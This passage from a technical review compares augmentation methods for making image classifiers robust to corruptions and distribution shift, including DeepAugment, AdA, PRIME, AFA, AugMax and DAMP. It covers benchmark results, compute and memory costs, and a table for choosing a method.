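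### Can the networks reproduce known corruptions?

To find out how well the condition holds in practice, Calian and colleagues took 640 random pairs of clean and corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C. For each pair, they searched for a weight change $\delta$ that makes the network turn the clean image $x$ into its corrupted version $x'$:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathrm{SSIM}\big(c_{\phi+\delta}(x),\,x'\big) - 10^{-5}\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

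The second term discourages large weight changes. After 50 optimisation steps, the average similarity was 0.91 for EDSR and 0.84 for CAE. Both networks reproduced most corruptions well, but not brightness or snow. CAE did better than EDSR on fog, frost and snow, and EDSR did better on most of the others.

Some reconstructions fail, which the averages don't show. Calian and colleagues report a mean score of 0.91 for EDSR, with a spread of ±0.26. If the spread is a standard deviation, it is close to 0.29, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean. Most of the reconstructions would then be nearly perfect, and a minority would hardly resemble their targets.

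A good reconstruction also doesn't show that training will ever produce the corruption. The search optimises towards a known target, whereas DeepAugment draws from a fixed list of operations, which may never combine to produce it. AdA may not reach it either, because it limits perturbations to a set radius, while the test has no such limit and only a weak penalty. At these settings, 50 steps of the optimiser can usually move a weight by at most about 0.05. If all of EDSR's 1,369,859 weights moved that far, the penalty would be only 0.034. In a layer with weights of around 0.02, changing each weight by 0.05 amounts to 250% of the layer's norm, while AdA allows 1.5% on CIFAR-10.

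The classifier results support this doubt. AdA with EDSR removes 54% of the plain classifier's errors on digital corruptions, 53% on blur and 45% on weather, but only 38% on noise. Yet the only two corruptions that EDSR reproduced poorly, brightness and snow, are both in the weather group. How well a network can reproduce a corruption is evidently a poor predictor of how much AdA helps with it.

Reporting the similarity both before and after optimisation would make the test more informative, because a mildly corrupted image already resembles the clean one. It would also help to apply the fitted weights to other images and check whether they produce the same kind of corruption. EDSR has about 446 weights for every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image, so the search may find weights that reproduce one image's noise pattern but distort other images quite differently.

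### Does augmentation only help with similar corruptions?

Mintun and colleagues argue that augmentation helps mainly with corruptions that look like the training distortions, even when different operations produce them. They first trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with one handcrafted transform, and tested them on motion blur. Shifting, shearing and rotating lowered the error, while colour changes such as posterizing didn't. The training overlaid several altered copies of each image, as AugMix does, so the result supports the earlier explanation of AugMix's gains on blur.

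To measure similarity, they used an ordinary classifier without its final layer. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the list of numbers that this classifier computes just before choosing a label. The effect of a transform $t$ is the average change in these numbers over a fixed set of images:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

The *minimal sample distance* between an augmentation and a corruption is then

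$$d = \min_{a\in A}\,\big\|\,f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\big\|,$$

where $A$ is a large random sample of the augmentation's transforms and the average runs over random versions $c$ of the corruption. The distance is small if even one sampled transform comes close.

Like the coverage condition, the measure depends on whether a corruption can occur in training, not on how often it does. A small experiment by Mintun and colleagues supports that choice. They trained classifiers on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise.

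They then trained classifiers on all 512 combinations of nine handcrafted transforms. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it already varies a lot between images and the measure averages over images.

If similarity matters this much, a method could do well on ImageNet-C and fail on corruptions of another kind. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to check this. They made 30 new corruptions and kept ten that were far from those in ImageNet-C, choosing severities so that both sets would be about equally hard for a plain classifier. They fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation performed. All the figures below are plain errors of a ResNet-50.

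| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Style transfer | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

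Every method gains less on the new corruptions. DeepAugment keeps 58% of its gain and remains the best single method in the table, while Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. The exact gains are uncertain because the DeepAugment results come from the released classifiers, whose training differed from the plain classifier's.

DeepAugment's average gain also comes mostly from three corruptions. The error falls by 28 points on single-frequency noise, 27 on blue noise (a pattern of scattered dark pixels) and 10 on concentric sine waves. Across the other seven corruptions it falls by an average of only 0.2 points, and on one of them, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, it rises by 4.5. Mintun and colleagues concede that blue noise resembles the impulse noise in ImageNet-C, so it may not belong in the new set. Without it, DeepAugment's average gain would be 4.4 points.

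The distance measurements didn't include DeepAugment, so similarity is only a likely explanation for this pattern. The pattern does fit the other evidence, because the corruptions with large gains are noise or fine, regular waves, and DeepAugment's strongest results on ImageNet-C were also on noise.

Some results count against a strong version of the objection. In Gavrikov and Keuper's tests, PixMix is more accurate on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, so augmentation doesn't always do poorly on unfamiliar corruptions. However, PixMix's blended pictures may resemble the new corruptions, in which case this result would support the objection. Mintun and colleagues also found that adding many transforms unlike the test corruption does little harm as long as a similar one is present. A broad method that occasionally comes close to many corruptions is therefore a sensible choice when nobody knows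 which corruptions to expect, and DeepAugment was designed to be broad.

They suggest that similarity could also explain why Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed with Taori and colleagues about synthetic benchmarks, because some of their natural test sets may look more like the synthetic corruptions than others do.

### 3D Common Corruptions

The corruptions in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar treat a photograph as a flat picture. *3D Common Corruptions*, a 2022 benchmark, also uses the geometry of the scene, so fog, for example, can be thicker around distant objects. Vaish and colleagues tested ResNet-50s on all three sets. Their method, AFA, adds waves of random frequencies and strengths to the training images.

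| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar | Accuracy on 3D Common Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| AugMix | 43.4% | 44.6% | 41.9% |
| TrivialAugment | 43.4% | 41.8% | 44.7% |
| PRIME | 49.2% | 46.4% | 47.2% |
| AFA | 46.2% | 47.6% | 46.2% |
| PRIME + AFA | 53.9% | 54.2% | 50.2% |

Similarity between the training augmentations and the test corruptions explains some of these figures. AFA gains most on ImageNet-C-bar, which contains two wave-like corruptions, and TrivialAugment shares some operations with ImageNet-C. But AugMix gains slightly more on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C here, whereas Mintun and colleagues found the opposite, so the differences between test sets also depend on how each group trained its classifiers.

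AugMix's gain almost disappears on the 3D corruptions, while PRIME's falls from 10 points to 6. The comparison doesn't include DeepAugment, and these results are a poor guide to how it would do. Many of DeepAugment's distortions vary with the local content of the image, but the networks that produce them, EDSR and CAE, receive no information about distance.

### Why rotation, viewpoint and geography stay uncovered

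Rotating a 224×224-pixel photograph by 10 degrees moves its corners by about 28 pixels but leaves the centre where it is. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, even after those weights are perturbed, so it can't move one part of the picture much further than another.

AugMix's rotations and shifts fill this gap easily, and AdA could do the same with the rotating layer that Calian and colleagues propose.

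A new viewpoint is harder to produce. A photograph of the front of a car doesn't show the back, so a program that draws the back needs information from another source. Changing the viewpoint keeps the label correct, but slightly perturbing EDSR or CAE is unlikely to add the missing side. Photographs from other angles, or images rendered from 3D models, are more promising training data.

Geography usually changes the objects themselves, as with the French storefronts. Almost none of such a shift belongs to $\Phi_1$ in the coverage condition, so the upper limit on the error is too close to 100% to be useful. This fits DeepAugment's failure on those storefronts and its small, uneven gains on clothing photographs.

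### Checking a new shift with a few sample images

The suggested procedure below combines Mintun and colleagues' distance with the reconstruction test. It includes a check on known corruptions because it is not a published protocol.

1. **Rule out changes of content.** Look at 20 to 50 samples and ask whether someone could produce the shift by repainting an ordinary photograph without moving or replacing anything in it. If not, these distortions are unlikely to cover it.

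2. **Make pairs.** Photograph the same subjects under both conditions, or imitate the change on clean photographs with an image editor. If neither is possible, compare the samples with clean photographs of the same classes in the same proportions. Differences in content will then make coverage look worse than it is.

3. **Draw distortions.** Pass all the clean photographs through the corruption network with, say, 1,000 random draws, and keep each draw fixed until every photograph has gone through. For DeepAugment, this means fixing the activation operations as well as the weights. With 50 photographs, this takes 50,000 passes, about 4% of the work of distorting ImageNet once.

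4. **Find the closest distortion.** Using a classifier trained without any of these distortions, compute the average change $f(a)$ for each draw and $f(s)$ for the new shift. Then calculate

$$r=\frac{\min_a\|f(a)-f(s)\|}{\|f(s)\|}.$$

An $r$ of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 means that no distortion is closer to the shift than the clean photographs are. If the shift has length 2.0 and the closest distortion is 0.6 away, $r$ is 0.3. If the closest is 1.9 away, $r$ is 0.95 and coverage is poor.

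5. **Calibrate the result.** Compute $r$ in the same way, with the same number of draws, for Gaussian noise and pixelation, where DeepAugment helps a lot, and for zoom blur and sparkles, where it hardly helps. If the values for the two pairs of corruptions overlap, ignore $r$ for the new shift too.

6. **Look at the closest outputs.** A small distance is no use if the distortion has removed the object. It is also worth repeating the comparison for individual photographs, because an average can hide distortions that suit some images and ruin others.

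7. **For AdA, add a reconstruction test with the real radius.** Search for weights that turn half of the clean photographs into their shifted versions, and shrink the change in each layer to the training limit after every step. Use one weight change for all of these photographs, then apply it to the other half. Coverage is plausible if the outputs are clearly more similar to the shifted photographs than the clean ones were.

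8. **Compare existing classifiers.** If the samples belong to ImageNet classes, label them and run both a plain ResNet-50 and the released DeepAugment version on them. Count the images that only one of the two gets right. With 50 images and an accuracy of around 50%, each classifier's score has a sampling error of about seven points, so a split of 12 to 2 is worth following up and a split of 5 to 3 isn't.

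## What the methods cost and when they are worth using

DeepAugment generates its distorted images once, before training starts, whereas AdA repeats its search every time an image is used in training. For most users this difference matters more than the choice of corruption network. Several later methods need no corruption network, and at least one performs about as well as DeepAugment on ImageNet-C.

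### One pass before training, or a small one during it

DeepAugment passes each training image once through EDSR and once through CAE. For ImageNet that makes about 2.6 million forward passes and no backward passes, because neither network is being trained. Hendrycks and colleagues fed in one image at a time, which probably leaves much of a graphics processor idle, but the job is easy to split across machines.

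Pass counts can mislead, because a pass through one network may take far more calculation than a pass through another. EDSR has 1.4 million weights and ResNet-50 has 25.5 million, so EDSR looks cheap. However, a super-resolution network never shrinks the picture, and it applies nearly every weight at every position. On a 224-pixel image this comes to roughly

$$1{,}369{,}859 \times 224 \times 224 \approx 69 \text{ billion multiplications},$$

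compared with about 4 billion for a ResNet-50. By this estimate, one EDSR pass costs as much as 17 forward passes through the classifier. That is still little next to the training itself. A backward pass takes about twice as much work as a forward pass, so 90 epochs of ordinary training cost about 270 forward passes per image, and making the EDSR copy adds about 6%.

Storage is the more obvious requirement. An uncompressed 224×224 colour image takes 150,528 bytes, so each distorted copy of ImageNet takes about 193 GB and the two together take about 386 GB. Saving the distorted images as JPEGs takes much less space but compresses every image again. JPEG compression is also one of the ImageNet-C corruptions, so a lossless format makes the test cleaner. For CIFAR-10, the two copies take only about 0.3 GB.

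Training can also take longer. An epoch that covers the clean photographs and both copies is three times as long as one that covers only the clean photographs. Drawing one of the three versions of each photograph per epoch keeps the epoch at its original length. Comparisons between DeepAugment and another method should check that both classifiers had the same number of updates, since longer training may help by itself.

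Any number of classifiers can use the saved copies, so a team that trains twenty networks on the same photographs only has to distort them once.

Noise2Net stores nothing and needs no preparation. It adds a forward pass through four random blocks for every image in every epoch, again without a backward pass. The slowdown depends on the width of the blocks and how well the hardware handles grouped convolutions, so timing a few hundred batches before a long run is worthwhile.

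### AdA's passes and memory

With $M$ search steps, AdA makes $M$ forward and $M$ backward passes through both the classifier and the corruption network. It then makes one more forward pass through the corruption network to produce the final image, and trains the classifier on that image in the usual way.

| Passes per image | Ordinary training | AdA on ImageNet ($M=3$) | AdA on CIFAR-10 ($M=10$) |
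|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, forward and backward | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Corruption network, forward | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Corruption network, backward | 0 | 3 | 10 |

Over 90 epochs on ImageNet, the corruption network makes about 461 million forward passes, 180 times as many as DeepAugment needs in total. The search can't reuse its results because the classifier keeps changing. Using four corruption networks doesn't increase the number of passes, since each handles a quarter of the batch.

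According to Calian and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training needs the same number of classifier passes as AdA for the same $M$, but it doesn't use a second network. Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT) requires the most computation of the three. By default, it repeats the whole search up to five times, then uses another 11 forward passes to bring the image within its perceptual limit.

AdA also needs a lot of memory, because every image has its own change to every weight of the corruption network. For EDSR these changes take 5.48 MB per image. A batch of 4,096 images, the size that Calian and colleagues used for ImageNet, would therefore need

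$$4{,}096 \times 5.48 \text{ MB} \approx 22 \text{ GB}$$

for the weight changes alone. With CAE the figure is about 37 GB, and with their small U-Net it is less than 1 GB.

The backward pass also needs the activations from the forward pass. A single layer with 64 channels produces 4.2 MB of activations for a 128-pixel image, nearly as much as all of EDSR's weights, and the network has many layers. Calian and colleagues therefore split each batch into "nano-batches", with eight images per accelerator on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. On 32 accelerators, for example, one ImageNet batch would take 128 rounds, each with its own three-step search.

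Calian and colleagues used 128-pixel crops to save computation. These have about a third as many pixels as 224-pixel crops, so four passes through the classifier take about as much computation as 1.3 passes at full size. Running AdA at 224 pixels would take about three times as much computation as they used.

On CIFAR-10, using four search steps, which were enough in the ablation, would cut the classifier passes from 11 to 5. But AdA adds so little to DeepAugment and AugMix there that even 5 passes are hard to justify if robustness to corruptions is the only goal.

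### PRIME, added noise and waves

The strongest competitor to DeepAugment is PRIME, which Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, built from three kinds of random transform. One warps the picture smoothly, another changes its colours, and the last filters it. PRIME applies these in several random chains and blends the results with the original, as AugMix does. The filtering step computes

$$x * (\delta + \omega'),$$

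where $*$ is convolution, $\delta$ is a filter that copies the image unchanged, and $\omega'$ is a small filter with random weights. The output is therefore the clean image plus a random convolution of it, much like a single linear layer of Noise2Net with its bypass. PRIME thus gets a network-like distortion from one cheap operation, and the warping supplies changes of shape that EDSR and CAE handle poorly.

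Modas and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 38.1% | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 52.6% | 60.4 |
| PRIME | 77.0% | 55.0% | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 75.8% | 58.1% | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment + PRIME | 75.5% | 59.9% | 51.3 |

PRIME does slightly better than DeepAugment on every measure. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PRIME took 1.27 times as long as standard training and AugMix took 1.20 times. Modas and colleagues did not time DeepAugment, saying that it requires training two large image-to-image networks. This is unfair to DeepAugment, because Hendrycks and colleagues used existing networks, both much smaller than a ResNet-50.

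PRIME's 2.9-point lead over DeepAugment is also uncertain, because the standard, AugMix and DeepAugment results come from earlier released classifiers that were trained differently. When Vaish and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with PRIME themselves, they got an mCE of 64.9 and a clean accuracy of only 72.1%. The two PRIME results differ by more than twice that lead. The ImageNet-100 comparison is better evidence, because Modas and colleagues trained all of those ResNet-18s. On corrupted images, PRIME reached 71.6% accuracy and DeepAugment 67.7%.

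DeepAugment is still useful alongside PRIME. Adding it lowered the mCE from 57.5 to 51.3, but also lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. A developer could therefore start with PRIME and make the DeepAugment copies only if the remaining errors justify the storage.

If noise is the main concern, adding speckle noise to the training images is simpler than using DeepAugment. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with this noise, which is stronger in bright areas. Its corruption errors for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise were 51, 47 and 55, compared with 49, 50 and 47 for DeepAugment. One line of code therefore gives nearly all of DeepAugment's advantage on noise. Speckle noise helped much less elsewhere, with a corruption error of 72 for pixelation, compared with 48 for DeepAugment, and an ImageNet-R error of 62.1%, compared with 57.8%. ImageNet-C's rules discourage training on similar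 noise, but developers who only need a model to work with a noisy camera don't have to follow them.

With AFA, the random-wave method of Vaish and colleagues, the classifier trains on the altered images alongside the ordinary ones and has separate normalization layers for the two kinds. Vaish and colleagues give the cost of several methods relative to standard training:

| Method | Calculation | Memory |
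|---|---|---|
| AFA | 2× | 1.62× |
| PRIME, without a consistency loss | 1× | 2.50× |
| PRIME + AFA | 2× | 3.06× |
| AugMix, with its consistency loss | 3× | 2.66× |
| AugMax, with five search steps | 8× | 2.35× |

AFA alone lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 68.0, and combining AFA with PRIME lowered it to 59.2. DeepAugment reached 60.4 from the same baseline. PRIME with AFA therefore roughly matches DeepAugment without any stored images, but it needs three times the usual memory during training.

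AugMix needs three times the calculation by this count, but took only 1.20 times as long in the experiments by Modas and colleagues, possibly because their processors spent part of the time waiting for data. Developers can get the most reliable figure by timing the method on their own machines.

### Searching over four numbers instead of a million

*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) applies AdA's idea to AugMix. It draws the handcrafted transforms at random but searches for the most damaging way to blend the results. With three chains, the search covers only four numbers, compared with 1,369,859 for AdA's search with EDSR. Three of the four are weights that add up to 1, and the other sets how much of the original image is kept.

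The small search keeps memory use low, and no blend can be more extreme than the images that go into it. Wang and colleagues report that training on ImageNet with a fast approximate search takes about 1.5 times as long as training with AugMix. They also found that AugMax alone improved only slightly on AugMix. The larger gains required new normalization layers in the classifier, which makes AugMax awkward to apply to an existing architecture.

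Vaish and colleagues compared AugMax with AFA on ImageNet, using ResNet-18s. Both started from AugMix, which had an mCE of 87.1. Adding AugMax lowered it to 80.6, while adding AFA without the consistency loss lowered it to 75.0, using a quarter of AugMax's compute. AugMix alone did worse than standard training (84.7), so the settings may not have suited it. Still, AFA's random waves helped more than AugMax's search over familiar transforms, so when compute is limited, adding a new kind of distortion is probably a better choice than searching for the worst version of an old one.

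### Disturbing the classifier itself

Another way to save is to drop the second network and disturb the classifier during training. The relaxed version of PAT by Kireev and colleagues does this. Instead of searching for a real image within PAT's perceptual limit, it changes the classifier's activations directly. If $\varphi$ is the first part of the classifier and $h$ the rest, it looks for

$$\max_{\|\tilde\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\; L\big(h(\varphi(x)+\tilde\delta),\,y\big).$$

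The method is called a relaxation because there may be no image that would produce the changed activations. Not requiring such an image reduces the projection to a simple rescaling and makes a single search step enough. In practice, the method perturbs several layers at once, including the pixels, which it changes slightly.

Kireev and colleagues measured these times for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

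| Training | Time | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8 hours | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| Adversarial training on pixels ($\ell_2$) | 1.3 hours | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| Relaxed perceptual training | 1.8 hours | 93.1% | 84.1% |
| PAT, fast version | 9.4 hours | 93.4% | 82.4% |

The relaxed method takes just over twice as long as standard training and leaves an error of 15.9% on corrupted images. AdA with EDSR reached 15.47% with 11 times the classifier passes, plus those through the corruption network. The architectures differ, so the small gap means nothing, but the difference in cost is large. (The 11.47% that Calian and colleagues quote for the relaxed method matches its result in combination with AugMix, so it isn't a fair figure to set against AdA alone.)

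Even plain adversarial training on pixels does nearly as well if the limit on the changes is small. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, which is common in research on attacks, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 73.8%, slightly below standard training. With a limit of 1/255, it was 82.7%. The larger limit may be a major reason why earlier reports found that adversarial training doesn't help with corruptions.

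On larger images the result is different. The relaxed method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on the corrupted version of ImageNet-100 only from 47.5% to 48.8%. In experiments by Modas and colleagues, DeepAugment raised it from 49.7% to 67.7% on what appears to be the same subset of classes. The training settings differed, but not enough to explain the difference between gains of 1.3 and 18 points. Kireev and colleagues left DeepAugment out of the first version of their comparison because nobody could guarantee that its distortions don't overlap with the test corruptions. That concern is reasonable for a benchmark, but less so for someone who wants a classifier to cope with noise.

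Random disturbances take even less compute. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) combines noisy augmentation of the images with noise in the classifier's internal features, and reports better robustness on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) introduces DAMP, which multiplies the classifier's weights by random numbers close to 1 during training.

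The reasoning behind DAMP is that a change in a neuron's input has the same effect as a change in its weight. For an input $x$, a weight $w$ and a disturbance $\varepsilon$,

$$w(x+\varepsilon) = w\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{x}\Big)x .$$

If a corruption raises an input from 10 to 12, the neuron responds as if the input had stayed at 10 and the weight had grown by 20%. DAMP draws its random factors independently of any particular corruption, so it imitates corruption in general rather than blur or snow specifically. It also produces no images, so a developer can't look at samples to see what the classifier is learning to ignore.

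DAMP takes about as long as standard training. It lowered error on ImageNet-C by about three points compared with a ResNet-50 trained with dropout, and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. DeepAugment lowered plain error by 11.5 points in the comparison by Mintun and colleagues, so DAMP is not a replacement for it.

One more inexpensive measure comes after training. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale activations using averages from the training images. If a deployed classifier starts to receive foggy pictures, these averages no longer fit. Modas and colleagues mixed them with averages from a few unlabeled corrupted images:

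$$\hat z = \frac{N}{N+n}\,z_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,z_{\text{new}},$$

where $z$ is a mean or variance, $n$ is the number of new images, and $N$ sets how much weight the old values keep. With $N=16$ and $n=8$, the new images count for a third. This raised DeepAugment's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-100 from 67.7% to 72.7%, more than switching from DeepAugment to PRIME did. PRIME gained as well, from 71.6% to 75.3%. The new images must share the same kind of corruption, so the method suits a fixed camera in fog better than a stream of unrelated uploads.

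### Do large pretrained models still need these distortions?

Almost all of this evidence comes from networks trained only on ImageNet or CIFAR. A developer in 2026 is more likely to start from a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, often a *vision transformer*, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. CLIP, an early example, was trained on 400 million images with captions. Kireev and colleagues noted in 2021 that such pretraining can make a model substantially more robust to distribution shift.

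The change of architecture alone doesn't make augmentation obsolete. Vaish and colleagues trained a compact transformer on ImageNet from scratch, and it gained about as much from PRIME as a ResNet-50 did:

| Training on ImageNet | ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet-C | Compact transformer, accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2% | 43.9% |
| AFA | 46.2% | 51.9% |
| PRIME | 49.2% | 54.1% |
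| PRIME + AFA | 53.9% | 58.7% |

However, transformers are usually trained with strong augmentation already, which leaves less to gain. Trinh and colleagues trained a small vision transformer with and without DAMP. With only basic cropping and mirroring, DAMP lowered the average error on nine difficult test sets from 79.6% to 72.2%. With two standard augmentations and longer training, it lowered the error only from 62.4% to 60.7%. A distortion network might have the same limit, although its images may differ more from the standard augmentations than DAMP's perturbations do.

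Web-scale pretraining also makes the usual tests hard to interpret. Web images include cartoons, blurred snapshots and heavily compressed files, so ImageNet-R may not be a distribution shift at all for a model trained on them, and parts of ImageNet-C may be familiar too. Hendrycks and colleagues raised the same doubt about ImageNet-R and Instagram pretraining. A high score on these tests therefore doesn't show that the model will handle kinds of images it hasn't seen.

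LAION-C, a 2025 benchmark, uses distortions designed to be unusual even in web-scale data. It appeared after the papers on DeepAugment, Noise2Net and AdA, so none of them includes results on it. A simple first test would be to run the released DeepAugment ResNet-50 and a plain ResNet-50 on LAION-C. If DeepAugment's advantage disappeared, that would support Mintun and colleagues' view that augmentation helps mainly with corruptions similar to its own distortions.

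RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, has a ranking for common corruptions. The ranking is useful for finding a strong model to download but less so for choosing an augmentation, because entries can also differ in architecture and training data. For example, a transformer may rank above a DeepAugment ResNet-50 because of its architecture, training data or augmentation.

The deciding experiment would fine-tune copies of one web-pretrained model on the same labeled photographs, using plain images, PRIME, DeepAugment or AdA. Hendrycks, Calian, Modas, Vaish, Kireev and their colleagues did not run it. Hendrycks and colleagues list Instagram pretraining and augmentation as separate remedies for the same ResNeXt-101, but include no network that had both. Calian and colleagues used only ResNet-50s.

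The Instagram results give some reason to expect a benefit. The network pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures had corruption errors of 49, 50 and 51 for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, while the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had 36, 35 and 34. Augmentation can evidently provide some robustness to noise that pretraining did not. The case is much weaker for renditions, where the Instagram network was already far ahead. Fine-tuning on distorted ImageNet photographs could even reduce accuracy on renditions, if the model loses some of what it learned from more varied pictures.

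DeepAugment also takes less compute than AdA for large models. Making the distorted copies takes the same compute whatever classifier uses them, so its share of the total shrinks as the classifier grows. AdA's search runs through the classifier, so its compute grows with the classifier. Trinh and colleagues needed 123 hours on a machine with eight V100 processors to train a mid-sized vision transformer on ImageNet. If time grows in proportion to classifier passes, a three-step AdA search would raise this to about 490 hours, not counting the time spent running the corruption network.

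A sensible first step is to test the pretrained model unchanged on labeled examples of the expected shift. If it does well, no augmentation is needed. Otherwise, a short fine-tuning run with PRIME takes little compute, and a DeepAugment copy of a small labeled dataset is quick to make. Either method should be compared with fine-tuning on clean images for the same number of steps, because fine-tuning alone can raise or lower robustness.

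### Choosing a method

| Situation | What to try | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A convolutional network trained from scratch on ordinary-sized photographs, with unknown corruptions ahead | PRIME, then PRIME with DeepAugment | PRIME needs no second network, and the combination has the lowest mCE of the ResNet-50s that Modas and colleagues compared |
| Many classifiers trained on the same photographs | DeepAugment with AugMix or PRIME | All of them can use the same saved copies |
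| Drawings and other renditions, with no suitable pretrained model | DeepAugment with AugMix, or Noise2Net if storage is short | Both reduce errors on ImageNet-R, and Noise2Net stores nothing |
| Mainly sensor noise | Noise added directly to the training images | Speckle noise nearly matches DeepAugment on noise |
| Tiny images, as in CIFAR-10 | AugMix or PRIME, perhaps with relaxed perceptual training | DeepAugment's results there are inconsistent, and AdA costs far more |
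| A fixed camera with changing weather, and a network with batch normalization | Any of these augmentations, plus updated normalization averages | Eight unlabeled images gave DeepAugment five more points |
| Corruptions together with very small pixel attacks, and plenty of computing power | AdA with DeepAugment and AugMix | It improves both, though the protection against attacks is weak |
| Deliberate pixel attacks as the main threat | Ordinary adversarial training | It protects better than AdA and needs no corruption network |
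| New viewpoints, countries or products | New photographs | Repainting old ones doesn't supply the missing content |
| A large web-pretrained model | The unchanged model first, then a short fine-tuning trial | Direct evidence for DeepAugment and AdA is missing, and the model may already handle the shift |
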